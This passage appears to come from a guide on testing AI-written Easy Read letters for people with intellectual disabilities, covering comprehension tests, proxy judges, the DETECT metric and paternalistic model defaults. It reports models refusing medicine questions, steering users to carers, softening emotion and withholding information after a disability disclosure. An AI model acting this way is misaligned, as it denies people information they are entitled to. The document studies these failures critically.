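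Two studies may provide better evidence on human-made Easy Read. UNSW Sydney's *Participant Information Statement and Consent Form* (2023) describes an Australian study of whether the format itself helps people with intellectual disabilities understand health information. National Taiwan University Hospital's *Easy-to-Read Content Effectiveness Evaluation* is recruiting 250 children and adolescents, more than four times as many participants as the largest study in the review.

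### A test plan for a benefits letter

Suppose a council wants a model to write its letters about housing payments. One of the standard letters says:

> Your housing payment will stop on 30 June unless you contact us by 12 June. If your rent has changed, please send us a copy of your new rent letter. If it has not changed, you only need to phone us to confirm this.

An editor first checks whether the model's version of the letter includes the deadline, the condition and both actions. If any of them is missing, that version fails and readers don't need to spend time on it.

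Someone who has seen neither the model's letter nor the human one should write the questions from the original, so that the wording doesn't favour either version. In the Austrian study, the questions were written to suit the originals and the professional versions, which may have put the model's texts at a disadvantage.

| Point | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | What is the last day to contact the council? | 12 June / 30 June / 12 July |
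| Condition | Sam does nothing. What happens to Sam's housing payment? | It stops / It stays the same / It goes up |
| Action | Sam's rent has gone up. What should Sam do? | Send the rent letter / Phone / Nothing |
| Action | Asha's rent is the same. What should Asha do? | Send the rent letter / Phone / Nothing |

The questions are about invented people, such as Sam and Asha, so that nobody has to discuss their own rent. The tester reads each question aloud and shows the answers on cards in random order, with pictures for everything except the dates. Readers keep the letter in front of them, as they would at home. Those who would rather act out an answer than choose a card can use a phone, an envelope and a calendar to show what Sam or Asha should do.

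A reader gets the point for the action only if they answer both questions correctly, because someone who thinks everybody should phone would get the question about Asha right by luck.

**Let each reader see only one version of a letter.** Anyone who has read the human version of this letter already knows the answers when the model's version arrives. The council therefore uses three letters of the same kind and divides 60 readers at random into three groups of 20, balanced by reading ability:

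| Group | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Human version | Model's version |
| B | Human version | Model's version | Original |
| C | Model's version | Original | Human version |

Each version gets 60 readings, one from each reader. The council also varies the order of the letters between readers so that no version always comes last, when people are tired.

With three answers to choose from, a person guessing at random gets the deadline right a third of the time and both actions right a ninth of the time. But many people could work out, without reading the letter, that a payment stops if you ignore the council. The council should put the questions to ten other people with intellectual disabilities who haven't seen the letters, and replace any question that most of them get right.

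**Set the threshold before anyone reads a letter.** Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that the result was good enough. The council could adopt three rules:

1. On every point, the model's version must beat the original by at least 15 percentage points.
2. On no point may it be more than 10 percentage points below the human version.
3. If fewer than 90% of readers get a point right with the version that the council chooses, it must also phone people who have not replied before it stops their payments.

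The third rule is necessary because a model can match a human writer even when half of the readers misunderstand the human's letter. Readers with very low scores stay in the results.

Suppose the test produces these numbers of correct answers out of 60:

| | Deadline | Condition | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20 | 20 | 7 | 47 |
| Original | 32 | 34 | 19 | 85 |
| Human version | 49 | 50 | 44 | 143 |
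| Model's version | 56 | 55 | 33 | 144 |

The model's letters fail the second rule because they scored 18 percentage points lower than the human ones on the action. The council would release them if it went by the total alone, where they did slightly better. In the first letter, the editor finds the line "Phone us or send us your rent letter by 12 June." It is short and clear, but readers can't tell from it which of the two they have to do.

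The human version is the better choice for now, but 16 of its 60 readers got the action wrong, so the council also has to make the phone calls.

A test of this size catches large failures but can miss smaller ones. If the model's version were really 15 points worse than the human one on the action, it would still satisfy the second rule about three times in ten. To be reasonably sure that the gap was no more than 10 points, the council would need around 250 readings of each version. Few councils could recruit that many readers, but several that used the same model could share questions and combine results.

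The editor can now correct the line about phoning, or change the instructions so that the model keeps each action with its condition. The next test needs new readers, because the first 60 already know what Asha should do.

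## When someone else judges for the reader

A test like the council's needs 60 readers, and new ones after each correction. Few developers can find that many people every time they change a model, so they often rely on proxies, meaning people or programs that judge in the reader's place. Experts judge texts faster than readers do, and language models are faster still. Korobeynikova and colleagues lacked the resources to have people score the training texts for DETECT, their German scoring program, so they had language models do it.

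Developers also use proxies when readers cannot take part in a test, but sometimes a different test would let them take part. Fellinger, Dall and colleagues (2020), in *Is it feasible to assess self-reported quality of life*, wanted to ask 61 deaf adults with intellectual disabilities in Austria about their lives. A pilot showed that these adults could not answer signed video questions on a computer by themselves. Keeping that format might have meant using proxies for everyone, but the researchers switched to face-to-face interviews in easy sign language, with smiley faces for the answers. Forty-one people completed two interviews six months apart, and twelve could not take part in either because they lacked a basic understanding of the questions.

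### What each kind of proxy knows

| Proxy | Knows well | May miss | Possible stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | The person's history, familiar words and signs of distress | How the person copes alone, and wishes they keep private | May want to keep upsetting or risky information away |
| Support staff | Daily routines, and how the person deals with letters | Life before they arrived or outside their shifts | The letter may be about their own employer |
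| Professional editors | The rules of Easy Read and the usual faults in drafts | What a particular reader already knows | May prefer their own house style |
| Language models | Wording, and differences between a draft and its original | Anything about this reader that nobody has written down | None of their own, but the developer wants a good score |

Family and staff often have to work out what someone feels from how that person behaves. In *Carers' interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking*, a study of people caring for someone with dementia, carers judged loneliness partly by whether the person had company. One carer admitted that a person can be chatting away and still feel lonely. Similarly, a supporter who sees someone nod while going through a letter can't tell from the nod whether they understood it.

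A proxy's interests can also differ from the reader's. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review, found that adults with Down syndrome and their proxies differed most over independence. Younger adults in particular felt that their caregivers held them back. A parent whose adult child feels held back may not be the best judge of whether a letter about moving out gives too much information.

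### How well proxies report on people's lives

Most of the evidence on proxies comes from questionnaires about quality of life, which cover topics such as health, friendships and mood. Researchers put the same questions to people with intellectual disabilities and to a proxy, someone who knows them. The largest of these studies, *Self and proxy rating of quality of life* (2010), compared the answers of 614 adults with those of 874 relatives and professional carers at six international centres. The two sets of answers were moderately related in all five areas of life. The adults generally rated their own lives higher than the proxies did, except on two questions about physical matters. How well the proxy knew the person was among the factors that best explained the differences.

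Other results range from close agreement to almost none. *Proxy-report in individuals with intellectual disability* (2022), a review of 50 articles, calls the findings mixed. In *Concurrence between subject and proxy ratings of quality of life*, McVilly, Burton-Smith and Davidson (2000) found high agreement between 24 people with mild intellectual disabilities and a parent or support worker, with very little over- or underestimation. They attribute this to a standardised questionnaire and to proxies who had close, regular contact with the person.

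Some of the disagreement between studies comes from what researchers count as agreement. An Irish study, *Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults*, and a Portuguese one by Jacinto, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), *Quality of Life in Individuals with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities*, both used the Personal Outcomes Scale questionnaire. In the Irish study, people's own total scores and their proxies' had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Jacinto and colleagues compared 21 people with 21 relatives or staff and found no match in any area, with most proxies giving lower scores. Both results could be true of the same group. If every proxy gave a score exactly five points too low, the correlation would be perfect even though every proxy score was wrong. Webb, Cuskelly and Owen (2024) reviewed such studies in *The use of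 proxy measurement of internal states*, and Webb's slides on the review recommend measuring both the correlation and the difference between scores.

Fellinger and colleagues measured several kinds of agreement in the same group. Three staff members answered for most of the 41 people, and the researchers asked them to answer from the person's point of view. The agreement measure used here ignores a constant gap between two raters, and a value of 1 means they agree perfectly on who scores higher or lower.

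| Answers compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The person's own answers, six months apart | 0.75 |
| One staff member's with another's | 0.61 |
| Staff members' with the person's at the first interview | 0.31 |
| Staff members' with the person's at the second interview | 0.48 |

The staff agreed with each other better than they agreed with the person, and they rated the person's life 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on a five-point scale than the person did. A developer who asked only the staff might have taken their fairly good agreement as a sign of accuracy, but the staff could have shared the same mistaken impression.

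It is harder to show that the people themselves were right. Their answers in the first interview had a correlation of 0.33 with a picture questionnaire they completed six months later, while the staff's answers had correlations of 0.17 to 0.27. The difference is small and comes from a small group. Because the people answered both times themselves, a habit of picking the happiest picture would also have made their two sets of answers more alike.

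### Facts, feelings and instructions

Proxies usually do better on things they can see. In the Irish study, the correlation was 0.91 for independence but 0.69 for wellbeing. *Perceptions of staff and family of the quality of life* compared the answers that 51 pairs of staff and relatives gave for people with severe to profound intellectual disabilities. The pairs agreed fairly well except on inner experiences such as pain. In the studies that Webb and colleagues reviewed, people reported higher emotional wellbeing than family or staff reported for them.

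Scott and Havercamp (2018) found an exception in *Comparisons of self and proxy report on health‐related factors*, for which 90 adults with intellectual disabilities chose their own proxies. The adults' and proxies' answers were related on how healthy the person felt, which is subjective, but varied on physical activity, which a proxy can at least partly observe. Perhaps people talk more about feeling ill than about going for a walk. Whatever the reason, a developer should check each question rather than assume that proxies can answer all the factual ones.

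For people with profound disabilities, there may be no self-report to check a proxy's answers against. The review *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility as a Descriptor* accepts that proxies are necessary for this group but finds no basis for calling any kind of proxy more accurate than another. It also notes that proxies seem to report what they can easily observe, which may not be what matters most to the person.

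The instructions to proxies matter too. *Proxy reporting in health* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between asking proxies for their own view and asking them to answer as the person would. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, a review of dementia research, found average agreement of 0.36 when proxies answered as the person would and 0.26 when they gave their own view. Both figures are low, and their margins of error overlap. According to *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting*, regulators' documents define a proxy as someone who answers as if they were the patient, and discourage this kind of reporting.

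These studies asked about people's lives, not about letters, so applying their findings to simplified texts is an inference. A supporter will probably know whether someone can use a calendar, but be less sure whether a sentence confused them or a picture felt childish. The direction of error may not carry over either. Proxies who underrate a person's happiness might also underrate their reading, or they might overrate it because the letter seems clear to the proxies themselves.

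### Experts' choices as a guide to readers' choices

Gao and colleagues tried this substitution with texts. They trained models on the choices of their four experts, then checked how often the models favoured the texts chosen by the four most consistent readers. The rate fluctuated around 50% throughout training, which is what guessing would give. The researchers conclude that experts' preferences carried over to readers only to a limited extent.

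The experts may still have been right about what these readers preferred. These readers' repeated answers barely agreed, so a perfect model would have matched only about 70% of their choices. Even on the experts' own choices, the actual models achieved only about 30% of the possible improvement over chance. Suppose that the readers had exactly the same tastes as the experts. A model that again achieved 30% of the possible improvement would score:

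50% + 0.3 × (70% − 50%) = 56%

The scores that Gao and colleagues report elsewhere for these four readers suggest a test set of 128 pairs. With about that many pairs, chance would typically move the result by 4 points, so 56% would be hard to tell from 50%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the experts share the readers' tastes completely or not at all.

The experts' consistency doesn't show that they judge correctly for readers either. An editor who always rejects long words would get a perfect agreement score on repeated pairs but still misjudge some readers. That editor would always choose "your condition" over "Down syndrome", although a reader with Down syndrome probably knows the term and may find "your condition" vague.

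A better experiment would ask experts to predict the results of a comprehension test. For each pair of letters, they would say which version will help more readers answer questions correctly, and the researchers would then run the test. Each result would combine many people's answers rather than depend on a single tap.

### DETECT and the people behind its "human" scores

DETECT is a proxy for readers' judgments, trained on scores from language models that are themselves proxies. Korobeynikova and colleagues collected 160 sentences from Austrian news and had six language models simplify each one. Three small language models scored the results from 0 to 100 for simplicity, preservation of meaning and fluency, following instructions based partly on German Easy Language guidelines. The researchers trained DETECT to predict these scores using 100 of the sentences and kept the other 60 for testing.

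To check whether DETECT's scores matched human judgment, the researchers had three native German-speaking experts score all 360 simplifications of the test sentences, and they mention no raters with intellectual disabilities.

| Quality | Experts' agreement with each other | Three models' correlation with experts | DETECT's correlation with experts | BERTScore's correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
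| Preservation of meaning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Fluency | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Simplicity | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

(The experts' agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, so it is not directly comparable with the correlations.)

DETECT is a real improvement over BERTScore at judging meaning, and an organisation could use a program like it to find drafts that need checking. But it was no better at judging simplicity. Disagreement among the experts explains part of this result, but not most of it, because the standard formula shows that the average of three raters who agree at 0.37 is reliable enough for a good judge to reach a correlation of about 0.8 with that average.

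The three models also had trouble distinguishing simplicity from meaning. Their scores for the two correlated at 0.82, compared with only 0.25 for the experts' scores. Half of the models' simplicity scores were between 89 and 91, and the experts' scores for texts the models rated above 80 ranged from 5 to 100, so a developer would learn almost nothing from a simplicity score of 90.

The formula for the total score has one good feature. If any of the three scores is below 25, the total is simply the lowest score, so fluent writing can't rescue a text that has lost its meaning. Otherwise the total is:

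0.4 × meaning + 0.4 × simplicity + 0.2 × fluency

A text that scores 20 for meaning and 100 for everything else therefore gets a total of 20, but if its meaning score rises to 30, the total jumps to 72. For official letters, a meaning score of 30 would still be far too low, so the developer should set a separate minimum for meaning.

The scoring models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and sometimes gave the same text different scores on repeated runs. Today's best models would probably be more consistent and follow the instructions more closely. But if researchers again check them against experts, a better result will show that the models predict experts better, without showing whether readers find the texts easier.

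### Models that play the reader

A developer can also tell a model to answer questions about a letter as if it had an intellectual disability, and can repeat the test a thousand times in an afternoon. But a capable model understands the letter, so it has to make up its mistakes. It will probably base them on what has been written about intellectual disability, much of it by people who don't have one. In the experiment with demographic labels described earlier, such instructions helped only with the groups whose judgments the models already matched best.

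A simulated reader needs to miss the same questions as a real reader, not just the same number. Suppose that a typical reader misses 20 of 40 questions about a set of letters, and the developer adjusts the model's instructions until it also misses 20. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the reader's, only about 10 of them will be on the same questions. The two will have the same score, but their results will match on only about half of the questions, which is no better than chance. An editor who relied on the model would rewrite some sentences that readers understood and leave some confusing ones alone.

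The developer should therefore compare the simulated reader's mistakes with real readers' mistakes question by question, using letters and results that were not used to adjust the instructions. The simulated reader should also rank versions of a letter in the same order as real readers do. Until a model passes both checks, it can suggest sentences for an editor to review, but its answers shouldn't count as evidence of understanding. An organisation that publishes such results should say that a model produced them, because it would be false to say the letters were "tested with readers".

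### Checking a proxy against readers

An organisation can find out how far to trust its own proxies by having them judge some of the same texts as readers.

1. Choose letters of the kind the proxies will judge later, including some that are likely to confuse people.
2. Let readers and proxies answer separately, without seeing each other's answers. Tell the proxies whether to give their own view or to predict the reader's answer.
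3. Show readers some of the choices twice.
4. For each question, calculate the agreement and count the errors in each direction.
5. Let proxies stand in only on questions where they track readers, and repeat the check when the model, the type of letter or the proxies change.

Raw agreement can make a proxy look much better than it is. Suppose that readers and their supporters judge 100 pairs of letters, and each group chooses version A 70 times:

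| | Supporter chose A | Supporter chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader chose A | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Reader chose B | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 15 = 70 pairs, or 70%. But if the supporters had chosen A 70% of the time without looking at the letters, they would still have agreed with the readers often:

chance agreement = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

kappa = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29

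A supporter who always chose A would also agree with 70% of the readers' choices, with a kappa of 0. Agreement was weakest in the row where readers chose B, where the supporters matched only half of the choices. With only 100 pairs, the true kappa could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

A low kappa between proxy and reader may partly reflect the reader's own guesses. Under the same assumptions as before, a proxy who knew a reader's preferences perfectly would have a kappa equal to the square root of the reader's own kappa on repeated pairs. A proxy's kappa of 0.29 is therefore roughly half the maximum if the readers' own kappa is 0.30 (a maximum of about 0.55), but only a third of it if their own kappa is 0.81 (a maximum of 0.90).

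Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. In *Agreement between Patient and Proxy Assessments of Quality of Life*, a study of older adults with cognitive impairment, patients and caregivers gave the same answer about self-care 96% of the time, but kappa was −0.03. Such answers include too few exceptions to show whether proxies can recognise them, so the sample needs some confusing letters.

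Suppose that the organisation also asks supporters to predict how 100 readers will do on two questions about a benefits letter. Together with the choice between versions, the results might be:

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa | Errors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the reader find the deadline? | 88% | 0.75 | 7 too hopeful, 5 too doubtful | Supporters may screen drafts between reader tests |
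| Will the reader see that the payment can stop? | 60% | 0.20 | 35 too hopeful, 5 too doubtful | Test with readers |
| Which version does the reader prefer? | 70% | 0.29 | 15 each way | Ask readers |

In the second row, 50 readers missed the warning, but the supporters expected 35 of them to understand it. If the council relied on the supporters, it would overlook most of the people at risk. The opposite error would be less dangerous, but it could lead an editor to remove information readers could have used.

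### Recording disagreement

When a reader and a proxy disagree, the facilitator should record both answers and mark which is the reader's. If the file contains only the final answer, nobody can tell whose it was. *The feasibility of using the EQ-5D-3L with adults* describes a trial that used a health questionnaire with adults with learning disabilities, in which some supporters overruled the person's answers. One researcher noted that a support worker had changed a man's mind about his answer on anxiety and depression.

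The record should also include the proxy's reason. "She says the letter is easy, but she put the form in the bin" is more useful evidence than an opinion such as "She wouldn't understand this", because the facilitator can go back and ask about the form.

If someone cannot answer at all, the organisation can ask a relative and a staff member separately what they have seen the person do, such as turn towards a photograph of the day centre or push it away. If the two accounts conflict, the result is "not known", and averaging them would hide that. If a supporter will explain a letter aloud, the organisation should also test whether the supporter understands it. The supporter can answer that test as a user of the letter, without guessing what anyone else thinks.

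### Which judge for which question

| Question | Who should answer it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text faithful to its source? | Someone who knows the subject and can read both texts | A line-by-line comparison, perhaps with a model looking for omissions first |
| Do readers understand it? | Readers | Answers or actions, checked against the original |
| Which version do readers prefer? | Readers | Repeated choices, with a way to say "no difference" |
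| Does it follow the organisation's rules? | An editor | The requirements sheet |
| Can a supporter use it to explain the matter? | Family and support staff | Their own explanation, checked against the original |

These judges will sometimes disagree, and a combined score would not show why. If readers prefer a short version of the letter about the scan, but the clinician finds that it omits the rule on drinking, the editor should restore the rule and ask readers to choose again. Readers' preferences should be used only to choose between versions that are faithful to the original and that readers understand. If an editor objects to an 18-word sentence, but readers understood it better than the two short ones meant to replace it, the editor should keep it.

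## Choosing defaults that do not decide for the reader

Readers can rarely tell what a model has left out of a letter. Developers decide much of this in advance through defaults, the ways a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything else. A default is paternalistic if it limits or softens what people receive, for their supposed good, without their choosing it. Some of the losses described earlier were accidents, but a paternalistic default may be working as its developer intended.

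These invented examples show how seven such defaults can look:

| Default | Original text or question | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping options or risks | You can have the operation, take tablets or wait. | You will have an operation. |
| Softening bad news | The cancer has spread and we cannot cure it. | You are still ill. The doctors will look after you. |
| Removing swearing or sexual content | My landlord is a lying bastard. | My landlord is not always honest. |
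| Childish tone | How do I open a bank account? | Wow, great question! Let's learn about money! |
| Steering to a carer | How do I renew my passport? | Ask your carer to do this for you. |
| Refusing more often | What happens if I stop taking my tablets? | I can't talk about medicines. |
| Simplifying after a disclosure | I have an intellectual disability. Show me how to calculate the interest on my loan. | Interest is extra money you pay back. |

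### Missing options and softened news

There are good reasons to leave information out. Someone reading a leaflet that lists 30 side effects can miss the two that mean they should go to hospital, and a person reading alone might panic at a blunt sentence about cancer. But a patient who doesn't know they could wait hasn't really chosen the operation. People also need bad news to decide what to do next, such as whom to see and what to ask the doctor.

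Television news is a good test, because much of it is upsetting and viewers can switch it off. *How to make easier news for people with a learning disability* (Kremer, 2025), a Reuters Institute report, describes 2005 BBC research that collected questionnaires from more than 550 people. Three-quarters of them watched television news, and participants' most frequent complaint about the stories was that there was too much bad news. A focus group debated at length whether some news was too disturbing to show, and the vast majority decided that broadcasters should show it, perhaps with a "health warning".

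Softening a story can also make it more frightening. Emily, whom Kremer interviewed, had seen a report about a fire at a Muslim community's building and felt anxious and overwhelmed. Kremer thinks more facts might have reassured her, such as where the fire was, how rare such fires are and whether anyone was still in danger. A model trying to protect her could easily have cut those facts along with the upsetting ones. But another woman covered her ears while Emily told the story. A warning would have let that woman avoid the story and still let Emily choose for herself.

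Kremer also cites American focus groups in which some participants' families kept them from watching the news in case it upset them. In the Easy Read version of the report, *How to make easy news for people with a learning disability* (2026), Kremer tells readers that news can be upsetting but leaves out the 2005 group's view that broadcasters should show it anyway. A reader whose family stops them from watching the news could have used that view to argue for being allowed to watch.

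### Swearing, sex and strong feelings

Some readers dislike swearing, and someone who repeats a swear word without knowing how strong it is may get into trouble. But a model that removes swear words also hides how angry or threatening a message was.

In *Access, voice in literary plain language ‘Getting into the swears a bit’*, Acton describes a change of mind about swearing in plain-language writing. Acton wrote the plain-language edition of *Year of the Tiger*, a memoir by the disabled activist Alice Wong, and kept every swear word because the words were part of Wong's voice and because Acton had seen people push artists with intellectual disabilities into being excessively polite. Acton then worked on an arts project that asked such artists, "What is shit in the world?" One company enjoyed the swearing, but an artist in another "hated it" and could not engage with the question. Acton wondered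 whether other people had taught him not to swear, but decided that the word was a barrier either way. Acton might now make two versions of the memoir so that readers could choose.

A second version takes a writer a lot of work, but a model could draft one in minutes. The author's wishes matter too. Wong died in 2025, according to the Institute on Community Integration, so she can no longer say what she would think of an edition without swearing.

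Models tend to soften language even when told not to. In *Emotion-aware text simplification of user generated content using LLMs*, Bezobrazova, Sokova and Orăsan (2026) had GPT-4o simplify 4,947 Reddit comments for people with learning disabilities, with instructions to preserve the emotion and not soften it. Swear words and other sensitive terms, such as "kill" and "stupid", appeared in 314 of the original comments but only 31 of the simplified ones.

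Sometimes the rewrite lost little, as when "pretty fucking scary" became "really scary". But GPT-4o also turned an angry comment ending "Quality shit post" into "Great funny post about this", so a reader might send a friendly reply to someone who was mocking them. In a smaller comparison, ChatGPT rewrote a racist remark as a report of what other people were saying, followed by "I feel angry and upset." Readers would think the person who posted it opposed racism.

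An emotion-labelling program gave 72.5% of the comments the same label before and after simplification. This is weak evidence in either direction because the program was right about only 71% of original comments in an earlier test, and no readers judged the results.

GPT-4o mostly kept words such as "gay" and "sex". Filtering sexual content is most justified when the reader may be a child or when someone may be pressuring them. For adults, not knowing about sex can be more dangerous than reading about it. A woman who has never seen a clear explanation of consent that uses the ordinary words for parts of the body will find it harder to say no or report abuse.

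### Friendly or childish

A friendly tone can make an official letter less frightening. When Kremer asked 31 people with a learning disability, autism or both whether easy news should be serious or fun, about half wanted it to be serious. One panel member, Kumudu, wanted it friendly but did not want to "turn it into a joke".

It is hard to measure where friendliness becomes childish. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a condescension score that rises when an answer says "you" more often, uses more analogies, announces that it is simplifying, underestimates the user or offers to change the level without being asked. The score would be a poor test of Easy Read, because Easy Read writers also address the reader as "you". A panel of readers could give the developer better examples of condescension, such as praise for asking an ordinary question or pictures of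 children in a letter about rent.

### Carers, professionals and refusals

Advising someone to get help is often right, and earlier studies found that many people understood more when a helper explained the text. But this advice is a problem when it replaces an answer the person could have used, and it can be dangerous when the question is about a carer who takes the person's money.

Frequent referrals don't prove that a model treats disabled people as less capable, because it may refer other people just as often. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports that 41 models, when tested on mental health questions, recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and in 66% of answers to clinicians. Mentioning a disability could hardly raise a rate of 95%, so a developer should test the effect of mentioning one on questions that rarely lead to a referral, such as how to renew a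 passport. The developer should also record whom the model recommends and whether it answers the question first.

A refusal can prevent harm when a wrong answer about medicine might injure someone who cannot check it. But the person still has the question and may guess or turn to a worse source. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, one disabled participant said that suggesting a walk outside was ableist because it ignored disabled people's circumstances. Another had been angry when ChatGPT advised getting help, but later thought it "did the right thing".

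Personal information can also make a model less useful for harmless tasks. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models tasks with no information about the user, with a short biography, or with the same biography plus "I have a mental health condition." GPT-5.2's average score on the harmless tasks was 62.3% with no information, 55.7% with the biography and 51.9% with the added sentence. More than half of the drop came from adding the biography, which mentioned only an ordinary job and hobbies, so comparing only the first and last scores would overstate the effect of mentioning the health condition.

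### What happens when someone mentions a disability

People may tell a model that they have an intellectual disability because they want easier answers, and ignoring this would be unhelpful. But readers differ so much that a model can't tell from the diagnosis alone what a person wants. Someone may know the subject well and need help with only one word.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reported that models gave worse answers to users with less education or weaker English, and that Claude withheld information from less educated users more often. *AccessEval* (2025) compared neutral questions with versions that mentioned one of nine types of disability. The largest difference in tone was for hearing impairments, where answers were over 67% more negative. Some of that may reflect the subject, since an answer about deafness is likely to contain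 words such as "loss" and "difficulty".

A much larger audit concerned autism, which many people have without an intellectual disability. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. When users said they were autistic, the models were on average about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate rose from 15.5% to 74.4%. The 11 autistic adults the researchers interviewed disagreed about such cautious advice. One said of it, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you", while another did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout".

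Upadhyay and colleagues put 500 specialist questions to five open models, with and without each of 26 user disclosures, including intellectual disability. This gave 65,000 pairs of answers. In one pair, the user asks for the derivation of an equation for pricing financial options. When the user mentions a screen reader, the model drops all the mathematics and compares an option to an insurance policy, although a screen reader can read equations aloud. The reading grade falls only from 14.2 to 11.8, which barely reflects the loss.

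The average results are harder to interpret. The researchers' main score measures what the second answer loses and mostly leaves out what it gains. Models rarely write the same thing twice, so even two answers to the same question would score above zero, and the researchers generated only one answer for each condition. The reading grade can rise or fall, and it fell by an average of 0.86, so the answers probably did become slightly simpler.

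The researchers also tested five commercial models on a small set of prompts, chosen because the open models had done badly on similar ones. Prompts that disclosed an intellectual disability produced 30 of the 330 answers but 8 of the 30 worst scores. All eight of those answers were about art, and two prompts could have produced all of them. The result is a reason to test more questions, but it doesn't show how often models treat people with intellectual disabilities this way.

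It is also unclear which answers those people would have preferred. In a separate test, 100 students and professionals who knew the subjects preferred the answers given without a disclosure 82.4% of the time. Their choices are good evidence that the answers given after a disclosure had lost technical depth, but a reader who wanted an easier explanation might have chosen differently.

### Dignity of risk and supported decisions

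Robert Perske named the main objection to protective defaults in a 1972 article on the "dignity of risk". He had visited Scandinavian services that let people with intellectual disabilities travel, work and form relationships, with the ordinary dangers these involve. He argued that overprotection denies people the chance to grow, and that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

Applied to information, this means telling people about an option even if they might choose badly, and telling them about its dangers, because nobody can choose to take a risk they don't know about. A leaflet that hides side effects to avoid worrying people fails Perske's test as clearly as one that hides the treatment.

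Article 12 of the UN disability convention applies a similar idea to the law. It recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, including the right to make decisions with legal effect. States must provide the support people may need to exercise that capacity. In substituted decision-making, someone such as a guardian decides for the person, often by judging what is in their best interests. In supported decision-making, the person decides, with help to understand the choices or communicate an answer.

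In General Comment No. 1, its 2014 interpretation of the treaty, the monitoring committee told states to replace guardianship and similar arrangements with support, and said that offering support alongside them was not enough. If nobody can work out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

Critics think the committee went too far. Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that its approach could leave people in a severe mental health crisis without treatment they need. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, they declared that they could keep substituted decision-making in some circumstances, with safeguards. Support can also turn into control, because whoever explains the options can influence the choice.

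The convention binds states, and Article 12 does not tell developers how to write a leaflet, but it is still useful to compare a model to a guardian or a supporter. A model that picks one treatment and hides the others is acting like a guardian. It is closer to a supporter if it explains them all and leaves the choice to the reader. The critics' hardest cases involve people who cannot make or express a decision at all, and those cases don't justify hiding a treatment from someone who is reading about it.

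### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapy chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

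The ban can apply even if the developer didn't intend the distortion, but it probably doesn't cover most protective defaults. A model that left out a treatment could change a patient's decision and cause serious harm, yet a court might not see a clumsy attempt at protection as exploitation. A childish tone would almost certainly be legal under this article. The article also doesn't require anyone to say what a simplified text omits or to provide the full version.

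### Settings that leave the choice open

A developer can avoid most of these defaults with five rules:

1. Let readers set the difficulty. Offer separate controls for easier words, pictures and length, and keep every option, deadline and serious risk at all levels.
2. Say what the text leaves out, specifically enough for readers to decide whether they want it.
3. Put the full text one tap away, with a button to hear it read aloud.
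4. Do not infer a disability from spelling, typing speed or earlier conversations. If the reader asks for short sentences, save that request and not a guess about the reason.
5. Let the stakes trigger extra care. Anyone who asks about a medicine dose or a large loan should get the same warnings and the same offer of help, whatever their diagnosis.

For a hospital letter, the notice could read:

> This letter tells you about 3 treatments and their serious risks.
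> It leaves out 6 side effects. They are rare and mild.
> Press 1 to read about them.
> Press 2 to read the doctor's full letter.

A note that "some details are missing" doesn't let readers tell whether those details matter to them. If a letter contains bad news, it can start by saying so and suggest reading it with someone the reader chooses, but it should still state the news clearly.

These rules are harder to follow when an assistant remembers earlier conversations. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 disabled American adults who used AI assistants or had cut back on them. Participants mostly told the assistant what they needed and kept their diagnosis for medical questions. They liked not having to repeat themselves, but the assistants' memory sometimes carried information about their disability into conversations where it didn't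 belong. They wanted to control where that information was used, how long it was kept and who could see it.

More controls are not always better. Four of the eight participants who discussed a switch for every message rejected the idea, even though the group had a lot of technical experience. Wohn and colleagues suggest that personalisation should fit each user's needs without being a burden. These aims conflict because a model learns about those needs by asking questions, which take effort to answer. A tool could start with one question, "Do you want easier words?", and let readers find the other settings when they want them.

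The fifth rule has a drawback too. People who don't need the extra warnings will have to read them, so the list of high-stakes topics should be short.

### A paired-question audit

A developer can look for hidden defaults by asking a model the same question with and without a disclosure. Yildirim's results are a good reason to include a version with a neutral personal sentence. The developer should also collect several answers to each version, to see how much they vary by chance.

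Suppose a developer writes 40 questions about topics like treatments, debts, moving out, passports and angry messages that need explaining. Each question appears in four versions: alone, after "I live near a park", after "I have an intellectual disability" and after "Please use easy words." The model answers each version five times, which gives 200 answers per version.

Beforehand, people who know the subjects list the options and serious risks that each answer should contain. A panel of people with intellectual disabilities decides which phrases are childish. The scorers don't know which version of the question produced an answer. These results are invented, and each percentage covers only the questions to which the measure applies:

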